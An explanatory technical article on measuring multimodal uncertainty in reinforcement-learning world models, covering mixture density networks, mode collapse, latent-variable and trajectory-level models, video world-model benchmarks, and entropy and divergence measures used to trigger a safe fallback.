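# Measuring multimodal uncertainty in reinforcement-learning world models for safe action

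## World models and futures with several modes

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This is slow, and in the physical world it can cause damage. A world model, usually a neural network, learns to predict the next state from the current state and a candidate action. The agent can test actions in the model before taking them, which reduces the trial and error it needs in the real environment.

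The same state and action can often lead to very different next states. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may step out or wait. A good prediction puts most of its probability on those two outcomes and very little on anything in between, so a graph of it has two peaks. Each peak is a mode, and a distribution with two or more modes is multimodal. (AI researchers also use "multimodal" in an unrelated sense, for systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.) Multimodal uncertainty is uncertainty over which of several separated outcomes will occur, rather than spread around a single outcome, and it matters for safety when one of those outcomes is a collision.

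### The transition function

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

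The transition function P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This notation relies on the Markov assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds no information about the next state. In a deterministic environment, P assigns probability 1 to a single next state for each pair of state and action. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over more than one next state, and this distribution can have any shape.

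Model-free methods adjust the policy from experience alone, without learning P. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that they may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. Model-based methods learn P, and usually R, and then plan or train with the learned model.

### Vision, memory, controller

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split an agent that plays a racing game into a vision part, a memory part and a controller. Each frame is an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The vision part is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image after passing it through a narrow middle layer. It reduces each frame to 32 numbers, the latent state z. The memory part is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state h from one time step to the next. It takes z, the action and h, and predicts the next z. Feeding each prediction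 back in as the next input produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of future states. The controller picks the action from z and h with a single linear layer of 867 parameters, compared with 4.3 million in the vision part and about 422,000 in the memory part.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained a vision model and then a memory model on them, and then searched for good controller weights. With all three parts, the agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. When the controller could not see the memory's hidden state, the agent scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled off sharp corners. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still describe current systems by this three-way split in their survey *World Models*, though a transformer or a diffusion model now often serves as the memory.

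The memory outputs a distribution over the next z, using a mixture density network (a network that outputs the weights, means and variances of a mixture of simple distributions). Ha and Schmidhuber justify this choice, which they admit may look like overkill, with a second game in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent must survive as long as it can. Whether a monster fires is a discrete event, and a mixture can give each possibility its own mode.

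They then trained the controller entirely inside the world model and varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's samples are. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic. Its samples never reached the mode in which fireballs form, so the imagined monsters never fired the fireballs, which are the only thing that kills the agent. The controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, where random actions last 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived for 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. The missing mode may not explain the whole difference between the two temperatures, because extra noise also makes it harder for a controller to exploit the model's other mistakes.

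### Where the modes come from

Chance in the environment is the simplest source of multiple modes. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a small maze with a ghost that picks uniformly among the open directions at every step, so no amount of data would let a model predict which one it will pick.

A predictor cannot observe the intentions of other people and machines. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) gives the driving examples of a vehicle that may brake or continue and a pedestrian who may cross or stop. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes a robot that approaches an obstacle and may pass it on the left or right because of hidden intent, noise in the interaction or an unmeasured variable.

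Partial observation has the same effect even when nothing in the scene moves. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes a robot with a fridge outside its view. If the fridge was always to the robot's right during training, a model that predicts a single future will predict a fridge whenever the robot turns right, even in a room where the fridge is on the left. The observation before the turn fits both rooms, so the prediction needs a mode for each.

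An unknown action also makes several futures possible. In the platform game that Sedlmeier and colleagues used, the current frame and the action determine the next frame. They created multimodal transitions by hiding the action, which can be left, right, jump or nothing, so that four next frames were possible.

Of these sources, only chance belongs to the environment itself. A driver's intention, the position of the fridge and the masked action are facts that the predictor lacks. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that earlier observations can partly make up for partial observation, but nothing can make up for true chance. For example, an agent cannot see behind itself, but it can remember what it saw there a moment ago. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their paper, give this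 as a reason to make the predictive part recurrent.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two kinds of uncertainty by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it remains however much data the predictor has, given what it can observe. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data can reduce it, and in this case a dictionary would settle the question.

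Sedlmeier and colleagues define multimodality by the shape of aleatoric uncertainty, which is unimodal if it has one peak and multimodal if it has two or more. Multimodality is therefore not a third kind of uncertainty, and the amount of aleatoric uncertainty does not determine how many peaks it has.

The clause "given what it can observe" matters in that definition because observing more can remove uncertainty that had been aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of points that overlap when the learner sees one feature of each point but separate when it sees a second. Seeing the masked action has the same effect. A model that never sees the action cannot reduce its uncertainty over the four possible frames, while a model that sees it has only one possible frame to predict.

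Recent work further challenges the textbook wording. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations and a hidden bit. Every training example comes from the first location, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about the bit. The task is to predict the label at the second location, where it equals the bit. One example from the second location removes the uncertainty, while a million more from the first leave it unchanged. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the data one can collect. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) likewise ties reducibility to a stated resource. For a world model, it makes sense to name that resource, such as more driving on the same roads, a longer memory, or another camera.

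Someone who has never seen the Swahili word has a belief with two peaks, although the word has one meaning. A learned model's prediction can likewise have two peaks because its training data didn't cover the situation, even when only one outcome is possible.

### An object that lands at −1 or +1

The simplest example of the problem is one-dimensional. After a certain action in a certain state, an object ends up near −1 or near +1 on a line, each with probability one half. Its position varies around each point with a standard deviation of 0.1. Y denotes the final position and B denotes the branch (near −1 or near +1).

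The mean of Y is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+1) = 0. In practice, Y never falls near 0, because 0 is ten standard deviations from both branches.

For the variance there is the law of total variance, by which the variance of a quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | B)] + Var(E[Y | B]) = 0.01 + 1 = 1.01

The 0.01 is 0.1 squared, the scatter within a mode. The 1 is the variance of something that equals −1 or +1 with equal chance, and it measures the uncertainty between modes. About 99% of the total therefore concerns which branch the object takes. That split is what a planner would want to know, and the figure 1.01 does not contain it. A single Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.01 agrees with the true distribution on both numbers and describes another world:

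| | Two branches | Single Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Number of modes | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of landing between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.38 |
| Probability of landing between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The Gaussian has its highest density where the object does not go, and its variance alone cannot show that there are several modes. Widening the curve does not help, as Huang points out for the robot and its obstacle. A broader Gaussian represents more uncertainty but still has one centre, and it may put much of its probability between the two valid routes, where the obstacle is.

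### Why squared error blurs the ghosts

Many predictors output a single next state instead of a distribution, and training penalises the squared distance between that state and the one that occurred. In the example, a model that always predicts +1 has an average squared error of 0.01 on half of the occasions and 4.01 on the other half, or 2.01 overall. A model that always predicts 0, which is impossible, has an average squared error of 1.01, about half as large. Training therefore favours 0, and more data only brings the prediction closer to it.

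Moerland and colleagues found this in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the ghosts are the most dangerous things on the screen and choose a direction at random at junctions. In 2015, Oh and colleagues had trained a feed-forward network on squared error to predict the game's next frames, and had published a video of the predictions. The method works well in deterministic games, but in the Ms. Pac-Man video the ghosts disappear when they reach a junction. The network predicts the mean of the possible next frames, which shows a fainter ghost in each corridor, so the ghost blurs away within a few frames. This evidence comes from watching the video, not from a measurement, but the mechanism is the arithmetic above.

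The problem persists in newer models. Porcher and colleagues report that world models predicting in the feature space of large pretrained vision networks remain largely deterministic and collapse several futures into "a single blurry mean".

### Critical states and the safety proposal

A state is critical if at least one plausible outcome of an available action is a serious failure, such as a collision. The designer must decide how probable an outcome has to be to count as plausible and how bad it has to be to count as serious. Sedlmeier and colleagues refer to "critical situations" without defining them.

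If there is a barrier between 0.8 and 1.2 on the line, the example's starting state becomes critical under any reasonable choice of the two. The object hits the barrier 48% of the time. The mean prediction of 0 is well clear of the barrier, and the single Gaussian gives a collision risk of 10%.

Having several modes is a separate property from being critical. If a ghost on the far side of the maze could turn left or right, the future has two modes, but neither is dangerous. A car sliding on ice towards a wall is in serious danger even though its future has only one mode.

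Sedlmeier and colleagues originally proposed measuring how multimodal the coming transition is from the mixture that the world model's memory component predicts, and they compared four such measures. When the measure is high, the system would switch to a safe policy or hand control to a human supervisor. They write that this makes it possible to "guarantee robustness", which is a strong claim given that their experiments covered only detection and left out the controller, so the fallback was not tested.

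They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for the fallback itself. Amodei and colleagues write that when inputs differ from the training data, a system should notice that it is performing badly, then act conservatively or ask a human, though there may not be time to ask. But a transition with several modes can be familiar. The pedestrian at the kerb is an everyday sight, and a world model can assign each outcome exactly the right probability.

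## How world models represent several futures

A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and a world model needs an output that can represent these two futures separately and give each a probability. A mixture density network represents the alternatives as a list of Gaussians with probabilities. Other models use a latent random variable, return a few weighted points, or generate one complete future per run.

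### Mixture density networks

Christopher Bishop proposed the mixture density network (MDN) in 1994 for problems where one input has several correct outputs and, as Huang recounts, their average can be a bad answer. The network takes the current state and action. Instead of a single next state, it outputs the parameters of a distribution over next states:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σₖ πₖ N(s′; μₖ, Cₖ), with k running from 1 to K

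Each N is a Gaussian, called a component. Its mean μₖ is the centre of one possible outcome, its covariance Cₖ describes the scatter around that centre, and its mixing weight πₖ is the probability of the component. All three depend on s and a, so the network can put nearly all the weight on one component in a clear situation and split it among several in an ambiguous one. The network passes K raw outputs through a softmax, which exponentiates each output and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.

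The training data contain only one outcome for each situation, not the whole distribution, so training minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log p(s′), of the outcome that occurred. For the object that lands near −1 or +1, the average negative log-likelihood is 1.42 under the best single Gaussian and −0.19 under the correct two-component mixture. (The value can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) The mixture therefore typically gives the observed position about five times as much density as the single Gaussian does.

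A component's responsibility for an outcome is its weighted density at that outcome divided by the sum of all the components' weighted densities there. After each outcome, the training step moves each component's mean towards the outcome in proportion to that component's responsibility. If one component starts nearer to −1 and the other nearer to +1, each soon settles on the branch it started nearer to.

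The memory component of Ha and Schmidhuber's agents outputs such a mixture. The mixture also depends on the recurrent hidden state, so earlier frames can change its weights.

A full covariance matrix grows quickly with the size of the state, from 528 separate entries per component for 32 numbers to more than 131,000 for 512. Most models therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one variance per number. Moerland and colleagues rejected mixtures because full covariances do not scale and diagonal ones lose the relations between the numbers. This objection is strongest when every number has its own mixture. When each component covers the whole state vector, choosing one fixes all the means together, so the model can still link "ghost on the left" with "ghost facing left". It loses only the relations within a component. Huang's compromise adds a few shared directions of variation to the diagonal.

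The designer also has to choose K in advance, and K is only an upper limit on how many components the model uses. The number in use may differ from the number of futures, because several Gaussians may trace one curved branch and a single wide Gaussian may cover two nearby outcomes.

### Mode collapse and winner-takes-all training

The mixture formula does not require different components to represent different real alternatives. If one component starts out closer to both branches, it takes nearly all the responsibility for every outcome, and the other hardly moves during training. The mixture may then act like a single Gaussian or leave out a branch. Mode collapse is a training failure in which a model represents only some of the real alternatives. In *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) still found frequent mode collapse after training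 the means first, then the variances and finally all the parameters together.

The remedy starts with winner-takes-all training. The network outputs several predictions, called hypotheses, of where a car or pedestrian will be, and training updates only the one closest to the real outcome. If a pedestrian steps into the road, training moves the hypothesis near the road towards the pedestrian's actual position and leaves the one at the kerb unchanged. This avoids the averaging that blurs the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

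Under this rule, one hypothesis can be the closest to two different outcomes, and it then settles between them. Hypotheses that are never the closest get no updates, so they stay at their random starting values. A relaxed version by Rupprecht and colleagues also gives the other hypotheses a small update. This helps some of them reach an outcome, but the surplus hypotheses are pulled weakly toward all the outcomes at once and gather in the middle, where they suggest a mode that does not exist.

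Makansi and colleagues proposed an evolving version of winner-takes-all training. At first, training moves all the hypotheses toward every outcome. The number of hypotheses moved toward each outcome then falls in stages until only the closest one moves. In their illustration with eight hypotheses and three outcomes, this number falls from eight to four and eventually to one. Each reduction allows hypotheses that were stuck between outcomes to settle on a single outcome.

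To test this, they simulated a crossing where a car and a pedestrian follow known rules, so they knew the true distribution of positions 20 frames ahead. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to move the probability in one distribution until it matches another. They also measured the oracle error, which counts only the hypothesis nearest to the real outcome. For comparison, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to get varied predictions.

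| Way of producing hypotheses | Oracle error | Earth mover's distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | 41.80 | 3.25 |
| Winner-takes-all | 6.96 | 3.94 |
| Relaxed winner-takes-all | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| Evolving winner-takes-all | 9.84 | 1.89 |

Lower is better in both columns, but the three winner-takes-all versions rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Plain winner-takes-all nearly always includes one good guess, but as a distribution its hypotheses are about as far from the truth as a single-point prediction, which scored 3.99. The oracle error doesn't penalise absurd guesses. The evolving version would suit a planner better, because a planner has to choose before it is clear which guess is right.

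The hypotheses have no probabilities of their own, so a second network turns them into a mixture. It outputs how strongly each of the 40 hypotheses belongs to each of four components. A component's weight is its average share of the hypotheses, and its mean is the average of the hypotheses weighted by how strongly they belong to it. Its variance adds the hypotheses' spread around that mean to their own variances, by the law of total variance. Finally, both networks train together on the negative log-likelihood.

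This two-stage method reached an earth mover's distance of 1.57, against 1.83 for a plain MDN and 2.43 for a single-peaked distribution. Makansi and colleagues had initialised the MDN with the evolving scheme too, which made it a strong baseline. On drone footage of a university campus, where each situation has only one recorded outcome, the negative log-likelihood was 9.33 for the two-stage method, 9.35 for a plain histogram over pixels and 9.71 for the MDN. The real footage therefore gives much weaker support for the two-stage method than the simulation does. The two-stage mixtures were also more multimodal by the self earth mover's distance (SEMD), although that measure does not show whether the additional modes are real.

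Huang's MDN-VJEPA keeps the ordinary mixture and adds safeguards to it. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict an encoded version of the future observation instead of its pixels. To prevent mode collapse, it has a penalty for dead components:

R = Σₖ max(0, ρ − r̄ₖ)²

Here r̄ₖ is the average responsibility of component k over a batch of training examples, and ρ is a small threshold. The penalty for component k is zero when r̄ₖ exceeds ρ. Because the penalty depends on the batch average, the model can still give all the weight to one component when a state is unambiguous.

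As a second safeguard, MDN-VJEPA adds a fixed positive minimum to every standard deviation. Without it, a component's mean could match one training outcome exactly while its variance shrank towards zero. The density there would grow without limit, and the likelihood-based loss would improve although the model had learned nothing useful.

It is unclear how much the dead-component penalty contributes. In Huang's first experiment, which has two branches of roughly equal frequency, both components stayed in use without the penalty. Rare dangers are harder to handle. If a collision occurs in one training example in a thousand, a component that models it perfectly still has an average responsibility of about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the penalty would push that component to account for outcomes other than the collision.

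### From modes at each step to whole trajectories

A planner needs sequences of states, and a model can predict the correct modes at every step but still produce implausible sequences. Suppose a model predicts the pedestrian's next twelve positions at once, using a separate mixture of two equally likely components for each step. If it samples a component independently at each step, the pedestrian jumps between the road and the kerb in all but one of every 2,048 sequences, on average.

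Such a model represents the future as a product over time of mixtures:

Πₕ [ Σₖ πₖₕ N(sₕ; μₖₕ, Cₖₕ) ]

Huang swaps the order of the two operations and gets a mixture of whole trajectories:

Σₖ πₖ [ Πₕ N(sₕ; μₖₕ, Cₖₕ) ]

The index h runs over future steps. In the second formula, the model chooses k once, and that choice sets the means for the entire sequence. Motion forecasters for road traffic, such as MultiPath in 2019, had already predicted whole trajectories, each with a weight. At any single step, the two formulas can give the same mixture, so checking one step at a time cannot distinguish them.

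The difference was large in MDN-VJEPA's Experiment 3. In short synthetic videos, an object turned up, turned down or went straight, and the observed frames did not show which it would do. A fixed function turned each frame into 12 numbers, so training changed only the predictors. Both versions had three components and were trained on the same data. Huang ran the experiment with five random seeds.

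| | Separate mixture at each step | Mixture of whole trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Futures represented at each step | 100% | 100% |
| Rate of switching between futures from step to step | 63.8% | 0% |
| Trajectories with at least one switch | 99.6% | 0% |
| Futures covered by a coherent trajectory among 64 samples | 7.6% | 100% |
| Energy distance to the true distribution of trajectories | 0.625 | 0.015 |

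Independent draws among three equally likely futures would switch two-thirds of the time, so the 63.8% is roughly what the formula predicts. The energy distance, computed from samples, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. A single Gaussian, which cannot represent separate futures, scored 0.670 on it. The separate mixtures were barely better than that on whole trajectories, even though they had learned the three futures and their probabilities almost perfectly.

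The zero switching rate could have been an artefact of keeping the same component number throughout. Huang checked this by matching each component's mean to the nearest true future at every step, and again found no switches. The task suits the method because the object makes one choice and sticks to it. When an object can change course or choose repeatedly, each possible trajectory needs its own component. A pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back adds one trajectory, and three successive left-or-right choices produce eight.

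An ordinary rollout instead samples one step at a time. If the state records that the pedestrian has stepped out, later predictions start from there, and the steps don't need to share a component number. But the number of branches can multiply at every step, so after several steps K Gaussians can generally no longer represent the distribution. Huang represents it with samples.

A model that predicts step 16 both directly and through 16 single steps may produce two different predictions. MDN-VJEPA has an optional training term that measures the energy distance between them and adjusts the one-step predictor to reduce it. Experiment 4 tested this term on a simulated process with a state of three numbers, in which recent turns made further turns in the same direction more likely. Two copies of the same partly trained model continued training, one with the term and one without.

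With the term, the disagreement fell by about 16%, from 0.0204 to 0.0172, averaged over horizons from 2 to 16 steps and scaled by how widely the true outcomes spread at each horizon. The drop appeared with all five seeds. At 16 steps there was no improvement, and the unscaled distance was 0.0075 without the term and 0.0076 with it. Without the term, the disagreement was largest at two steps and shrank later, as the process settled into persistent patterns.

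Agreement did not make the rollouts more accurate. With the term, their energy distance to the truth at 16 steps rose from 0.0041 to 0.0064. Without it, the rollouts had been closer to the truth than the direct predictions, which were at 0.0060, so the term may have made the better predictor more like the worse one. The distances are small for all the predictors, but a monitor should not treat agreement between the two routes as a sign that either is right.

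### Latent variables

A conditional variational autoencoder represents alternatives through a random input. Moerland and colleagues chose it for their maze with ghosts because it is easy to sample from and can describe outcomes of complicated shape. Its latent variable u is a random quantity that stands for whatever the state and action leave open, such as the direction a ghost will choose. (It is different from the latent state, which is the compressed observation.) The distribution of the next state is

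p(s′ | s, a) = ∫ p(s′ | u, s, a) p(u | s, a) du

To predict the next state, the model draws u from the prior p(u | s, a), and a decoder network turns the draw into a state. Different draws can produce very different states, even if u is Gaussian and so has only one peak. For example, the decoder can turn negative values into "left" and positive ones into "right". A smooth decoder must pass through intermediate states between the two, so a few draws may produce those states.

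During training, an additional network q also receives the outcome and infers which values of u could have produced it. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

E[log p(s′ | u, s, a)] − KL(q(u | s, a, s′) ‖ p(u | s, a))

The expectation is over values of u drawn from q. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the outcome. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. It keeps the two close, which matters because only the prior is available when the model predicts.

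The second term can also cause the model to ignore u. Moerland and colleagues give the example of two outcomes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and a latent variable with two values. When the first outcome occurs, q should assign the first value a probability close to 1, say 0.999. The prior should still assign it 0.3, so the divergence between them is about 1.20. Any model that uses u well will have some divergence of this kind. Early in training, however, the decoder cannot yet use u, so the easiest way to improve the training objective is to make q equal to the prior, after which u carries no information about the outcome. To prevent this, they set a minimum below which reducing the divergence no longer improves the objective, using 0.07 for each latent variable.

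One comparison covered three kinds of latent variable: plain Gaussians, Gaussians reshaped by a series of invertible functions (a "flow"), and discrete variables. Discrete variables seem well suited to representing separate futures, but picking a single category gives no useful gradient. During training, the model therefore adds random noise to the log-probabilities and takes a softmax instead. Lowering the softmax temperature as training proceeds brings the result closer to a single category.

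The first test was a one-dimensional function with one branch for low inputs, two for middle inputs and three for high inputs. The average negative log-likelihood on new data was −0.48 for discrete latents, −0.33 for Gaussians with flow and −0.29 for plain Gaussians. A network that received random noise but had no inference network q scored 4.49 and never learned the branches. The models with latent variables also learned to ignore the noise where the function had only one branch. A safety monitor needs this to avoid false alarms in ordinary situations.

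The second test was the maze, a 7 by 7 grid with an agent and two ghosts. Six coordinates with seven possible values each make 117,649 combinations, too many to list as separate outcomes. Discrete latents had the best negative log-likelihood (2.20, against 2.52 for plain Gaussians), but plain Gaussians had a lower divergence from the true distribution (0.91 against 1.26). Moerland and colleagues concluded that the differences were small and that plain Gaussians were a safe choice for problems of this size. In a 12-step rollout, the model predicted the agent's own moves with certainty and spread its predictions for the ghosts. Moerland and colleagues left planning with the model to future work.

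A Gaussian latent is more limiting when there is little processing between it and the outcome. *Improving Generative Imagination in Object-Centric World Models* (2020) explains that a simple latent for an object's movement can represent how far the object turns left, but struggles to represent that it might turn either left or right. The paper's model therefore samples a higher-level variable for the object's behaviour, which a network turns into a distribution over positions that can have several modes.

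Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their policies inside a world model's rollouts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the model's state as combining a recurrent part, which carries memory forward deterministically, with a random part, which the model samples at every step. The first Dreamer used Gaussians for the random part. The second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), replaced them with a vector of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. Ten variables with four values each would allow more than a million combinations, so the model does not need a separate component for every future.

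As in the conditional autoencoder, one distribution over the random part uses the current image, and another predicts the random part without the image. Rollouts use the second distribution. Dreamer uses a "straight-through" estimate of the gradient, which means it passes the sampled category forward but calculates the training update as if it had passed on the smooth probabilities.

A categorical distribution can put high probability on two codes and none on the codes between them, but the codes have no built-in meaning. Two codes may decode to nearly identical frames, while changing a single variable may turn a clear road into a collision. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a full distribution but rolls out only one trajectory from it, so a given rollout can miss a rare branch that the model represents. The paper instead uses a particle filter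 to carry several candidate states forward in parallel, such as one for "left" and one for "right", and keeps continuous latents, which have smoother gradients.

### A finite set of weighted futures

In *Branch-JEPA*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-JEPA*, replace the single predicted future of an ordinary JEPA with a short list.

An encoder turns the observed scene and the action into a context vector. K separate predictors each use this vector to produce one encoded future, and a router network assigns each future a probability. A shared decoder then decodes each future separately, for instance into a six-second path for a car. The model never averages the futures, and each one covers a whole sequence of time steps, so the steps in a sequence all belong to the same future.

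Specialisation, one of the two kinds of training the architecture allows, is winner-takes-all with probabilities. It moves the branch closest to the real outcome towards that outcome and trains the router to give that branch more weight. This separates the branches well, but each outcome updates the position of only one branch.

Full-set training scores the whole list at once with the Energy Score:

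ES = Σₖ πₖ d(xₖ, y) − ½ Σₖ Σₗ πₖ πₗ d(xₖ, xₗ)

Here y is the real outcome, the x's are the branches and d is a distance. The first term is the average distance from the branches to the outcome. The second gives credit for distance between branches, and duplicates earn none. For the object that lands at −1 or +1 with equal probability, ignoring the small scatter, the average scores of some two-branch predictions are as follows (lower is better):

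| Branches | Weights | Average Energy Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Both at 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| −2 and +2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |

A prediction scores best when its branches have the correct positions and weights. In this example, spreading the branches too far apart scores as badly as merging them at the impossible midpoint. Song and colleagues prove that if the true distribution consists of at most K points, only that distribution achieves the best score. They add that the proof does not guarantee that a neural network will find it, and a branch whose weight has fallen close to zero can still go unused.

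On recorded driving data, full-set training gave better distributions than the winner-takes-all alternatives. However, the list doesn't describe the variation around each of its points. Huang contrasts it with Gaussian components, which describe the variation within each branch but can also assign probability to regions where no outcomes occur. That variation may determine whether a car passing close to a barrier hits it.

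### Diffusion and token-based models

Many recent world models generate video. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, leaving a clip that fits the past frames. A token-based model turns frames into discrete codes and predicts future codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Both can generate almost any kind of future, but only one per run. To estimate a probability, the user has to run the model many times and count how often that outcome occurs.

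Counting samples works badly for rare events. If the model gives a collision a probability of 1%, 16 samples have only about a 15% chance of containing one, and about 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance. If no sample contains a collision, the cause may be chance, or the model may underestimate the probability of a collision. Three benchmarks from 2026 suggest that such underestimation also occurs.

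*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested six video generators on nine scenes with known odds, such as a die, a forked ramp and a roulette wheel, using 32 videos of each scene from each model. In Veo 3.1's videos, the die landed on the same face every time. On a board of pegs where a ball should land in the central bin 24.6% of the time, it landed there far too often in most models' videos. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene that produced enough readable videos, 28 departed significantly from the true odds. Some two-way choices were close to the true odds. In Cosmos3-Super's videos of a person turning left or right, the split was within two percentage points of even. With 32 videos, the test detects only large errors and provides little information about rare outcomes, since a fair roulette wheel would land on green less than once in 32 spins on average.

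Classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes samples follow the prompt more closely, may be part of the cause. Sadeghi and colleagues could vary it in only one model, where weaker guidance produced a wider spread of outcomes but also more videos without a readable result.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the possible outcomes a video generator produces and, separately, how accurate their probabilities are. It tested eleven generators with 50 videos for each of 50 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the researchers could list the valid outcomes but not their probabilities. There, the models produced on average between 42% and 72% of the listed outcomes, though some of the missing ones may also be rare in reality. LTX-2.3 covered the most outcomes, while Cosmos 3 Super had the most accurate probabilities. Generating up to 100 videos produced more of the outcomes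 but hardly improved the probabilities. A planner that draws more samples from such a model will therefore find more possible outcomes, but its estimates of their probabilities will remain about as inaccurate.

The evidence from driving is the most relevant to safety. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven world models continue 200 recorded traffic scenes, 16 times each, and compared quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead with what happened next. If the samples followed the real distribution, the real value would fall outside the range of all 16 in 11.8% of cases. It did so in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one scene, chosen to show the failure, the vehicle ahead braked, but none of the 16 futures from the model Orbis 2 contained any braking.

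A real outcome can fall outside the samples because the samples are too narrow or shifted to one side, so these rates do not count missing modes directly. Liu and colleagues also group the models into driving and general-purpose models, not by architecture, so their results do not show whether diffusion or token-based models keep rare outcomes better.

Other researchers search for the rare outcomes directly. *StressDream* (2026) adjusts the initial noise of a driving video model until the clip shows a requested event, such as a collision or a pedestrian crossing. In five test scenes, clips made with 20 adjustment steps matched the requested events better than the best of 40 random samples. These clips can serve as test cases, but they don't show how likely an event is, because the search changes how often it appears. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*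 (2026) similarly notes that a prompted collision is useful for training, but that making a decision under uncertainty requires a calibrated estimate of risk.

A method can search for rare futures and still estimate how probable they are. Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide a population of samples towards a rare event and weight each sample to correct for the guidance. On a diffusion model of the climate, they estimated probabilities between one in a thousand and one in 100,000, 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. The method has not yet been shown to work on a world model for reinforcement learning, and it estimates only the probability that the model assigns to the event. If a driving model almost never predicts that the car ahead will brake, the method will give braking a low probability even if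 real cars brake often.

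## Four measures of multimodality in a predicted mixture

A monitor that decides whether to hand over control needs to reduce the predicted mixture to a single number, which should be high when the predicted outcomes fall into separate groups.

Statisticians have long searched for separate peaks in data, a task called "bump hunting". Sedlmeier and colleagues considered one such method, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which narrows its search range step by step until it finds a region with unusually high values. It may fail to tell two peaks apart in data with two or more dimensions, which rules it out for game frames. They therefore used four measures computed from the predicted mixture, two from earlier work and two of their own.

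### The definitions

The predicted mixture p = Σₖ πₖ pₖ has components p₁ to p_K with weights π₁ to π_K. All logarithms are natural, so entropies and divergences are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

**Mixing coefficient entropy (MCE)** is the simpler of the two measures that Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed:

MCE = −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ / ln K

The numerator is the Shannon entropy of the weights, H(π). It is zero when one component has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all the weights are equal. Dividing by ln K keeps the measure between 0 and 1.

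**Weighted average Kullback-Leibler divergence (WAKLD)** is their second proposal:

WAKLD = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) is the average of ln(pᵢ(y)/pⱼ(y)) over outcomes y drawn from pᵢ, and it is zero only if the two components are the same. Each divergence is multiplied by the weights of both components, so a component with little weight has little influence, whether it appears as pᵢ or pⱼ. For two Gaussians with means μᵢ and μⱼ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(2σ²).

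**Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD)** goes back to Lin in 1991. In its weighted form, it is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the components:

JSD = H(p) − Σₖ πₖ H(pₖ)

H(p) is the differential entropy, −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy, which can be negative for a narrow distribution.

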